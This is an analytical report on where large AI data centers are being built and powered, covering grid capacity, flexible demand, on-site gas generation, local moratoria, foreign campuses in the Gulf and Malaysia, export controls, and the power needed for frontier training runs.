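Utilities also fear building plants and lines for a customer who then leaves. AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus, stopped signing new data center agreements in March 2023, when it expected 30 GW of additional demand. It resumed in July 2025 with a new tariff. For 12 years, data centers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use none of it. The tariff gives the utility less reason to prefer small customers, but only companies with strong finances can accept such terms.

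Smaller sites help less when a whole region is short of power plants. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia, Ohio, Pennsylvania and other eastern states, buys generating capacity in advance through auctions. Its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of what it needs for reliable service, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. Five 1 GW campuses inside PJM would need as much generation as one 5 GW campus. A developer would have to move some of them to another region, build its own plants, or use less power when demand on the grid is highest.

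### How much room could flexible data centers find?

Utilities build enough power plants to meet demand in the busiest hours, so many are idle the rest of the time. Across the 22 regions that Norris and colleagues studied, average demand was 53% of peak demand. They asked how much new demand these regions could meet without new plants if the new customers cut their use during the busiest hours.

They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for regions that account for 95% of U.S. peak demand. For each region, they took the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the limits that the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load, L, to every hour and calculated how much of it customers would have to give up:

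share given up = Σ max(0, D + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

Here D is the existing demand in each hour, P is the limit for that season, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose a region has a limit of 100 GW and gains 5 GW of new load. When existing demand is 90 GW, the new customers can use all 5 GW. When it is 98 GW, the total would reach 103 GW, so they must give up 3 of their 5 GW. For each region, Norris and colleagues searched for the new load L at which the share given up, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen level.

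| Share of yearly energy given up | Room for new load | Hours per year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Epoch AI describes the 76 GW result as requiring data centers to throttle their chips for 22 hours a year, but that figure converts partial reductions into the equivalent hours of complete shutdown. Customers would partially reduce their power use in about 85 hours a year, and in nearly nine-tenths of those hours they could keep at least half their power.

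The cost to a developer would be small. Thomas estimates that AI data centers earn $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt per year. At $11 billion, a 1 GW campus would lose about $28 million a year by giving up 0.25% of its output, but more than $900 million by opening one month late. The developer might lose less computing by using batteries or generators, or by sending work to a campus where power is plentiful.

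These reductions in power use are easier to make with campuses in several regions. In California, over 90% of the reductions would fall in winter, while in the area served by Arizona Public Service, over 90% would fall in summer. A developer with sites in both could move inference away from whichever site had to reduce its power use. In a synchronous training run, it could give that campus a smaller share of each batch.

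The results also favor smaller sites because many regions have little spare capacity. At the 0.25% level, PJM has room for 13.3 GW, but half of the 22 regions have room for less than 2 GW each, which a single giant campus could use up.

The 76 GW estimate covers only generating capacity. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission lines, so a new campus could overload nearby lines even if the region had power to spare. They also left out limits on how quickly power plants can start and change their output. However, they ignored the reserves that utilities keep above past peaks, which makes the estimate too low. All new customers, including factories and electric vehicles, would share this capacity, and a federal outlook cited in the study projects that peak demand will grow by as much as 128 GW by 2029. PJM's auction shortfall suggests that its planners no longer see much spare capacity.

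Some companies and regulators have begun to use flexible demand. Google agreed with the utilities Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to shift or reduce its data centers' power use when the grid is under stress, according to Duke University's Nicholas Institute. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect customers larger than 75 MW during shortages.

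Texas regulators have also let data centers share existing power plants. In Freestone County, a 760 MW data center will draw on a 1,099 MW gas plant. By May 2026, the regulators had approved two such arrangements. Both require the data center to cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes when ERCOT asks, so that the plant's full output goes to the grid.

SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects more developers to solve their power problem with on-site generation than with flexible demand. That seems likely for the largest campuses, because cutting use for a few hours a year doesn't help a site that has no transmission line or substation big enough to serve it the rest of the year.

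### How much on-site generation do campuses use?

*On-site generation* is power produced at the campus, usually from gas. Some campuses run entirely on it. Others use it until the utility connects them and then keep the generators for backup, as xAI did at Colossus 1.

In mid-2026, at least four sites were running on-site plants as their main or partial power supply, with a total capacity of about 2 GW. The two Colossus campuses had 1,498 MW of gas turbines, three-quarters of the total. Abilene had 360 MW, about 44% of that campus's current IT power. The rest was a 132 MW plant in Sterling, Virginia, owned by the developer Vantage.

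Thomas expects about 3 GW of behind-the-meter plant capacity by the end of 2026. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the same figure, but for the computing hardware that such plants supply rather than the plants' own capacity.

Planned capacity is far larger. Thomas found about 90 GW, Rabobank gives more than 130 GW, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) gives 177 GW for gas alone. Holbrook and colleagues, who count only binding equipment orders, find 75 GW. Their figure is the best guide to what developers are committed to, but ordered equipment can still go unused if a project fails.

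Developers accept the expense because delay costs them more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for a campus with 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion, and that selling a model's outputs can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt per year, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. Thomas's estimate of $10 to $12 billion a year is closer to what a company earns by renting out the computing. At that rate, paying for the plant takes five or six months, still much less than the wait for a grid connection.

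### Does on-site power favor very large campuses?

Suppliers now sell data centers gas engines of 0.5 to 20 MW each, so a developer can build a plant of almost any size. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year of nonstop operation usually needs a full federal air-permit review, which can add years, while a smaller plant often needs only a simpler state permit.

Other costs also favor bigger sites. A gas pipeline needs a route, permits and a trench whether it serves 100 MW or 2 GW, and doubling its diameter lets it carry more than five times as much gas. Financing is also hard for small developers. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer, customers want a believable opening date, and the developer must pay deposits on equipment before it can offer that date. The companies best able to solve this problem are AI developers and cloud companies that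 want a lot of power at once.

Thomas's figures show how large the plans are. The averages in the last column come from dividing capacity by the number of projects.

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | On-site generation | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 0.2 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 0.5 GW |

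Developers are therefore planning plants several times larger than those they have built. Many of the largest could shrink or never be built, because 60% of the planned capacity has no permit yet. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, one developer plans a 4.5 GW plant but has not announced a main customer.

Some AI data centers now have plans for more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, though Epoch AI knew of none in 2025. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of IT power and about 2.6 GW of gas engines, with most of the power likely to arrive in 2027. Project Jupiter in New Mexico, also for OpenAI, will have 1.3 GW of IT power and about 2.5 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

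Both campuses need almost twice as much generation as IT power. Cooling and other overhead explain part of the difference, and the rest is probably spare capacity for when units fail or need repairs. If the ratio is the same at other off-grid campuses, the 90 GW in Thomas's list would support less than 50 GW of computing hardware.

### Local opposition in 2026

Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their local area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

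On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the largest set of such votes on record, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). They favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

The 40 results vary in strength. Voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. Nine of the other results were non-binding votes. The rest concerned zoning, tax incentives, future votes or particular sites. The measures came from places where people had organized around the issue, so the near-unanimous result is weaker evidence about the average American town than Gallup's survey is.

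Ohio accounts for eleven of the seventeen bans, yet it also had more on-site generation for data centers under construction than any other state in mid-2026. A state law passed in 2025 lets regulators approve these power plants within 45 days, without a public hearing. A town can ban data centers, but a developer can often find another town nearby with the same gas supply and state rules.

A statewide moratorium would be much harder to avoid. In Virginia, State Senator Russet Perry has proposed a three-year pause on new data centers. From July 1, 2027, local governments could not approve rezonings, special-use permits or site plans for them (Scott, *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*, 2026). The bill would also stop state permits for data centers and related energy infrastructure (Krishnan, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*,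 2026). Under the bill, developers could no longer get around a slow utility by building their own power plant, as Vantage did in Sterling. The pause is meant to give the state time to plan for data centers' effects on the grid and electricity bills (Potomac Local News, *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill*, 2026).

Legislators have filed several such bills for the session that begins in January, but none is law. Governor Abigail Spanberger's plan, announced in September, does not include a moratorium. *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026) describes the plan as a move against secrecy.

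Virginia has more than 680 data centers in operation or planned, according to The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026). None of the five largest AI campuses is there, however. A moratorium would probably move cloud computing and inference to other states more than it would interrupt frontier training.

### What happens to blocked projects?

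The November bans are too recent to show where developers will go. Earlier cases, most of them involving permits or grid connections, give some idea of how developers respond when they can't build as planned.

| Project | Obstacle | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Slow grid connection and local air permits | Put the power plant across the state line in Mississippi |
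| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | The state blocked a gas pipeline | Kept the site and switched to fuel cells, with completion likely to slip to 2028 |
| Vineland, New Jersey | No air permit for a 400 MW gas plant | Kept the site and turned to fuel cells |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | No grid connection for many years | Kept the site and brought in gas turbines |
| New Albany, Ohio | AEP Ohio's pause and lack of capacity | Meta and the developer EdgeConneX are building gas plants in the same business park |

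None of these developers replaced its campus with several smaller ones. In four cases, the developer kept its site and changed how it would get power. At Colossus 2, xAI moved only the power plant, a short distance into Mississippi, whose border is a few hundred meters from the campus. The state let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026.

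These are well-known projects with rich customers, so they had better chances than most. Other projects have failed, and Holbrook and colleagues describe an emerging second-hand market for their turbines, so another developer may use the equipment elsewhere. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight projects as contested, blocked or canceled, alongside 96 large AI sites that are operating or under construction, but its list of disputes is too short and selective to give a failure rate.

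Developers are most clearly moving toward permissive states. Five states have 83% of the on-site generation that Thomas found, with Texas far ahead. Holbrook and colleagues write that developers now choose where to apply for permits almost as carefully as they choose equipment. In Wyoming, some build in existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review. Restrictions elsewhere seem to concentrate planned campuses in a few states, even if the number of campuses grows.

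### Anthropic rents wherever power is ready

The best evidence that scarcity spreads a developer's computing comes from Anthropic. Demand for its coding and office products surprised the company in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and it could not wait for its main suppliers to finish new campuses. The table lists some of the contracts it signed that year.

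| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to rent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Several more gigawatts, with 1 GW of Amazon's own chips due in 2026 | April |
| Google | Several more gigawatts | April |
| CoreWeave | Capacity from a new supplier | April |
| SpaceXAI | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | May |
| Volta | $10 billion of computing over six years | August |
| Nscale | 460 MW for $45 billion over six years | August |

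Anthropic was willing to use almost any supplier with power and chips. Colossus 1 belongs to a competitor, SpaceXAI, but it already had both. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI more per year than it had spent on all its computing in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium. Anthropic also signed a $10 billion computing deal with Volta, a cloud startup that was about a week old (Stanciuc, 2026).

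The Nscale contract is also expensive. It costs $45 billion (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*) for 460 MW (Kobie 2026, *Reports*), or about $16 million per megawatt per year. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius about $11.6 million per megawatt per year for the Vineland site. Newer chips may explain part of the increase. Anthropic evidently didn't find the price too high, because by October it was discussing a second contract of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*.

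Anthropic signed contracts for 14.8 GW in 11 months, on top of 1 to 2 GW reserved earlier, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Better Data Center Project could link only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of this to particular sites, so the location of at least a third of the capacity is unknown. The project expects on-site gas plants to supply about 2.5 GW. Anthropic has also reserved 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion, which could let it develop sites where no landlord has power ready.

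Anthropic is using more suppliers, but it still relies on large sites. Its main Texas campus will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. Its Nscale capacity will add another location to the many it uses, but that location is another giant campus, Monarch in West Virginia, where the first phase is planned at 2 GW and Microsoft has already signed up for 1.35 GW. If the two contracts don't overlap, Anthropic and Microsoft will together take nine-tenths of that phase.

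## How much frontier compute will sit outside the United States?

Developers who can't get enough power at home could build abroad, but most frontier compute will probably stay in the United States at least until early 2028. Among the large sites for which Epoch AI publishes dated estimates, campuses outside the United States have about 7% of the computing capacity. If every site opens on schedule, their share will rise to about 12% in January 2028. Most of the foreign growth would come from one campus in Abu Dhabi, so compute would spread to another country but not to many more sites. That campus depends on American export licenses, and Iran has threatened to attack it.

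### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Only 200 MW of the cluster is due in 2026.

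| Part of the project | Size | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5 GW | Officials are reconsidering the design |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Under construction |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Due by the end of the year, opening not confirmed |

The National (2025) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the completion date for Stargate UAE's first phase. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still put the opening before the end of the year, and no public confirmation has followed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists current capacity as zero and gives December 1 as the projected opening date for the first two buildings. Its newest satellite image, from November 2025, shows both partly finished and predates the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing the buildings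 with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late.

If the first phase opens as projected, it will have about 253,000 H100e, a quarter of Abilene's capacity and a sixth of Colossus 2's. That is roughly the capacity of 100,000 of Abilene's chips, so the first phase alone would have close to the capacity used in the run that produced GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, with about 2 million H100e. Epoch AI's projections put it level with Google's Goodnight campus in Texas at that point, and well behind Meta's Hyperion (3.7 million) and QTS Cedar Rapids (3.5 million), which are also in the United States. The date looks early because it assumes eight more buildings, and the satellite image shows no clear sign of work on any of them. G42 said in October 2025 that the gigawatt would take three years, which means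 late 2028. By then, OpenAI's campus in New Mexico should have 5.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

### How the war changed the plan

After the United States and Israel bombed Iran, it began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

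In a September 11 Reuters report, published by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), four people familiar with the government's plans said the 5 GW project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would continue where it is, with some added protection. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a decision.

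This project might turn into several smaller campuses, though none of the blocked American projects in the previous section did. A missile strike that would disable a single campus would remove only part of a network's capacity. Spreading out helps inference much more than a synchronous training run, which stops when any site drops out.

The UAE could still train a model across several sites if they were spread around the country. No two places in the UAE are more than about 500 km apart, so a signal would take at most about 2.5 milliseconds to travel between sites, and Nvidia has trained a model across twice that distance with little loss of speed. The country would need a private fiber network like Microsoft's. The new sites could still be very large, since four of them would have to average 1 GW each to provide the remaining 4 GW.

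### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has even larger plans but much less under construction. It aims to have 3 GW of data centers by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

| Site | Plan | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh | 6 GW on six plots | Humain invited bids for the first 100 MW in October 2026 |
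| Oxagon, in the Neom development | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction, with the first opening in late 2027 |
| Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each | Due in spring 2026, opening not confirmed |

The 6 GW figure comes from MEED Projects' *Humain*, a construction database that in May listed progress at Al-Saad as zero. The contract in MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) covers 100 MW, a sixtieth of that figure, with an option to double it. Work has started on 100 MW at Oxagon, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). The plan for Riyadh and Dammam dates from August 2025, when Humain's chief executive described it in Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025).

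Two loans from November 2026 show that Saudi Arabia's plans for computing capacity are far ahead of its funding for chips. One provides up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW. The other provides up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, the hardware for 25 MW would cost about $650 million, so the second loan would cover less than half.

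Reaching 3 GW would cost about $114 billion at Epoch AI's full-price figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its two owners, the Public Investment Fund and the oil company Saudi Aramco, have committed about $2.6 billion for future investment. With the two loans, these sums total less than $6 billion, enough for about 150 MW. Customers may bring their own chips, and Saudi Arabia can borrow far more, but the money for the larger plan is not yet in place.

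Customers could be as hard to find as money, as Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, warns. Three deals from the autumn add up to at most 150 MW:

- Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).
- An unnamed American customer will take 50 MW of an 84 MW expansion with Nvidia chips (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).
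- Amazon plans to offer up to 50 MW with Humain by 2028 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026)).

The Nvidia expansion would add about 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). If all were current-generation chips, they would provide about 68,000 H100e, less than 5% of what Colossus 2 has now. Some will be newer and faster, but HUMAIN is still a regional cloud business rather than a rival to the largest American campuses.

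### Where large foreign sites already operate

The largest known AI campus outside the United States is in Malaysia and gets much less attention than the Gulf projects. The table ranks sites outside the United States and China by operating capacity.

| Site | Operating capacity, H100e | Projected capacity, H100e | Chip owner and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | No further growth projected | Unknown |
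| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | No projection | Oracle, user unknown |
| Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | 470,000 in September 2027 | Nscale, for Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE | None confirmed | 2.0 million in January 2028 | Probably G42, for OpenAI |

Nusajaya, with 473 MW of IT power, recently ranked fifth in the world on Epoch AI's list, though Meta's Prometheus has since passed it. About half of Nusajaya's capacity is less certain. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* counts four buildings as operating because they looked nearly complete in spring 2026 and should have been ready by October. Without them, the campus has 240 MW and 282,000 H100e, and would still be the largest in the table.

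Nusajaya is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Singapore imports its power and water, and its 2019 halt on new data centers helped start Johor's boom (Fortune 2025). The halt therefore contributed to one of the world's largest AI campuses being built just over the border. This example may be relevant to Virginia's legislators, although Singapore has far less land than Virginia and its developers had to cross a national border.

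European sites are much smaller so far. Sines now has only about 2% of Colossus 2's capacity, though it could become a large campus by late 2027. DayOne also plans a 560 MW campus near Helsinki, according to Baxtel. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists sites in Norway, Argentina and the UAE among OpenAI's plans. In September 2025, OpenAI and the British cloud company Nscale announced a British project that would start with about 8,000 chips. A month later, Google announced a campus of around a gigawatt in Visakhapatnam, India. Neither project is among the sites with dated estimates.

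The European Union's plan would spread compute more evenly. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, €30 billion would buy a little under 1 GW, or about 130 MW per site. All seven together would be smaller than Colossus 2 is today. They would give several countries their own AI computing, but a developer that needed a frontier-scale cluster would have to link most of them.

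Epoch AI's dated estimates cover 56 sites, five of them outside the United States. The newest figures add up to about 830,000 H100e at the four foreign sites that are operating and about 11 million at the American ones. By January 2028, the foreign total would reach 3.3 million. Stargate UAE accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase and Sines for the rest. Without Stargate UAE, the foreign share would fall from about 7% to about 5% over that period, because the American campuses are growing too.

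These shares cover only the largest known campuses, so they probably leave out smaller foreign sites and much of China's compute. The omissions matter less for frontier training because it requires large sites, which are the easiest to find.

### China

The largest Chinese site with dated estimates is Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. It had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, a little over a quarter of New Carlisle's capacity at the time. China may have larger sites that Epoch AI has not covered, and Zhangbei may have grown since.

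The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. China can build power plants and data centers quickly, so chip supply probably limits its campuses more than electricity does. Chinese chip makers can make up part of the shortfall, but a campus with slower chips has fewer H100e for the same power.

Export controls have not stopped Chinese developers from training strong models. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 controls. A cluster of that size needs only a few megawatts, so a count of only giant campuses would miss some of the most important training outside the United States. However, DeepSeek-V3 used far less compute than the largest American runs.

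The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to rent computing abroad. The rules have mainly restricted where chips can be shipped, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't import them. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has data centers in Johor, as do Tencent, Microsoft and Oracle. DayOne has worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance there, according to BeBeez. These reports don't show who uses Nusajaya, the largest AI campus outside the United States, but it could be serving a Chinese developer. If so, American export policy helped put compute in a third country, and stricter rules on renting could empty part of the campus.

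### What decides where the chips go

The US government decides how many American chips reach the Gulf. It had restricted exports to the UAE because of the country's close ties to China, according to The Times of Israel. To get the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The whole country had only a couple of thousand at the time. The department gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance, according to Saudi Compute.

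If each GB300 counts as a single chip, 35,000 of them provide about 88,000 H100e, roughly a third of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs. Epoch AI writes that reported agreements suggest a higher limit of 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year for G42, Oracle or both. One year at that limit would fill the first phase almost exactly. Two more years would fill the remaining 800 MW only if each chip were worth almost nine H100e, compared with about two and a half for a GB300. Newer chips are faster, so this is possible, but licenses could easily delay the full gigawatt even if G42 finishes the buildings on time.

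Gulf governments have money and energy to offer, but they can also invest the money in the United States, which can make the American campuses bigger. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a deal that pairs the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in American sites. Gulf funds have also discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Epoch AI lists G42 as a user of Lake Mariner, the American campus where Anthropic rents Google chips.

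At full size, the 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Even where energy is cheap, a campus that large needs new power plants, though a government that wants the project can approve them faster than an American utility can connect a new customer.

Many governments also want computing within their borders so that a foreign company or government can't cut them off. Stargate UAE offers only part of this independence. G42 will probably own the chips, but the models will be OpenAI's, and the United States can refuse licenses for the next generation of hardware. A country that wanted full control would also need its own developers and a supply of chips that no other government could stop.

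Security matters because a data center that runs a model holds a copy of its *weights*, the trained values of its parameters. Serving a model abroad therefore exposes its weights just as training it there would. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying for the training, and the weights of even a 2-trillion-parameter model would fit on a single portable drive. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping its newest model at home and sending older ones abroad. Security conditions in a license could also limit which models a campus runs, even if it has plenty of chips.

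### Will foreign campuses train frontier models?

OpenAI's statements about Stargate UAE mostly concern serving users. It describes uses in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport, and says the site could provide computing within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. A signal would take 32 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, a delay users would hardly notice. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has likewise presented AI services as something the UAE could export.

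OpenAI also describes Stargate as a way to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could include training. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and a subsidiary of the telecommunications company stc plan a 250 MW first phase for training language models as well as inference, according to Saudi Compute. Neither statement commits anyone to training a frontier model at these sites.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas. Google and Anthropic rarely disclose where they train, so the lack of a known frontier training run abroad is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one. Size no longer prevents training abroad, at least for runs like those of 2026. If Epoch AI is right that all of Nusajaya's buildings are running, the campus has more than twice the capacity of 100,000 of Abilene's chips. But OpenAI already has a campus in Texas that is four times as large as the first phase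 of Stargate UAE, with experienced staff and no threat of missile attack, so it has little reason to move its most expensive runs abroad.

The largest training runs may also become too big for the foreign sites. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the biggest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e, more than Stargate UAE would have even on Epoch AI's schedule. If the UAE builds the rest of its campus as a network of sites, an even larger run there would have to span several of them.

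Foreign campuses are more likely to contribute to training by generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. The main training site could stay in Texas because, at the same bandwidth, sending new parameters to Abu Dhabi would take only a fraction of a second longer than sending them to another American campus. Abu Dhabi's chips could generate rollouts whenever local users didn't need them, but the weights of an unfinished frontier model would have to leave the United States.

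## Do better chips and algorithms shrink the site that a frontier run needs?

Better chips and algorithms quickly shrink the site needed to match an existing model, but the site needed to train the best model keeps growing. Since 2020, developers have increased the computation in their largest runs four- to fivefold a year, while chips have gained only about 40% a year in energy efficiency. The power needed for a frontier run has therefore doubled or tripled each year. Such a run can still fit on one campus. OpenAI's largest run up to September 2026, which produced GPT-6 Astra, needed about a quarter of the power that Abilene has today.

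### How much power a run needs

The power that a training run draws depends on four quantities:

P = C ÷ (E × U × T)

C is the number of operations in the whole run. E is the number of operations the chips can perform per joule at peak speed. U is *utilization*, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve on useful work, and T is the length of the run in seconds. P is the power of the whole facility if E counts the energy for cooling and other overhead, and IT power otherwise.

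Epoch AI's 10 GW network provides a check. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 chips performs up to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 8-bit precision and needs 196 kW, including overhead. That makes E about 1.84 × 10¹² operations per joule. The run takes 5 × 10²⁸ operations, at 30% utilization, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

P = 5 × 10²⁸ ÷ (1.84 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 10.5 GW

The extra half gigawatt comes mostly from rounding. Training the model, which has 4 trillion active parameters, on 2,000 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations, which requires 10.1 GW.

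### The size of the GPT-6 Astra run

Greg Brockman gave the number of chips himself. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he calls Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". (GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia sells.)

Some reports, including PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), mistook the 100,000 chips for 100,000 server racks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) traces the mistake to a post by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that mentioned the number and the type of rack in one phrase. The chips would fill about 1,400 racks, while 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips and draw about 14.5 GW of IT power, nearly as much as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's data explorer combined.

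Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI named a Texas site, which is almost certainly Abilene. After the release, the head of Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, said publicly that GPT-6 Astra came from there. OpenAI's other big Texas campus, in Shackelford County, had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

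At 196 kW per rack, each chip accounts for about 2.7 kW of facility power, so 100,000 chips need some 270 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that each of the campus's eight buildings has about 103 MW of IT power for roughly 50,000 chips, so the same run would use 206 MW of IT power, a quarter of the campus's 824 MW. The 270 MW figure isn't directly comparable with the 824 MW because it includes cooling. The overhead at Abilene may also be somewhat higher than in the 10 GW example, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* converts 200 MW of IT power there into about 300 MW for the whole facility.

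The Abilene campus was much smaller while OpenAI was training Astra. Only two buildings, with about 100,000 chips in total, were operating until late May 2026. Two more opened then, another two by September 10, and the last two around the start of November. OpenAI hasn't said when the run took place, but it must have ended some time before the model's release on September 3, because the company delayed the release for extra safety tests. The run therefore used about half of the campus's chips at the time if it took place in the summer, or essentially all of them if it was in the spring.

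So the size of the Abilene campus may well have limited the size of the Astra run. OpenAI also had chips elsewhere, including at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, but it has not said that it connected any of them to Abilene for Astra. If it was short of chips at Abilene, it apparently preferred a smaller run on one site to a larger one across two.

### How fast the inputs are changing

| Quantity | Change per year | Uncertainty |
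|---|---|---|
| Computation in frontier runs | 5 times more | Other estimates range from 4 to 5, with little recent data |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 40% better | 28% in an estimate that starts in 2010 |
| Length of notable training runs | 20% longer | Long-run trend that can't continue for many years |
| Computation needed for a given capability | About 10 times less | 80% range of 2 to 50 times |

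The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which tracks the five largest language models at each point since 2020 and was last updated in November 2026. The long-run trend is well established, but the current rate is not, because companies have mostly stopped disclosing enough information for others to estimate their training computation. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

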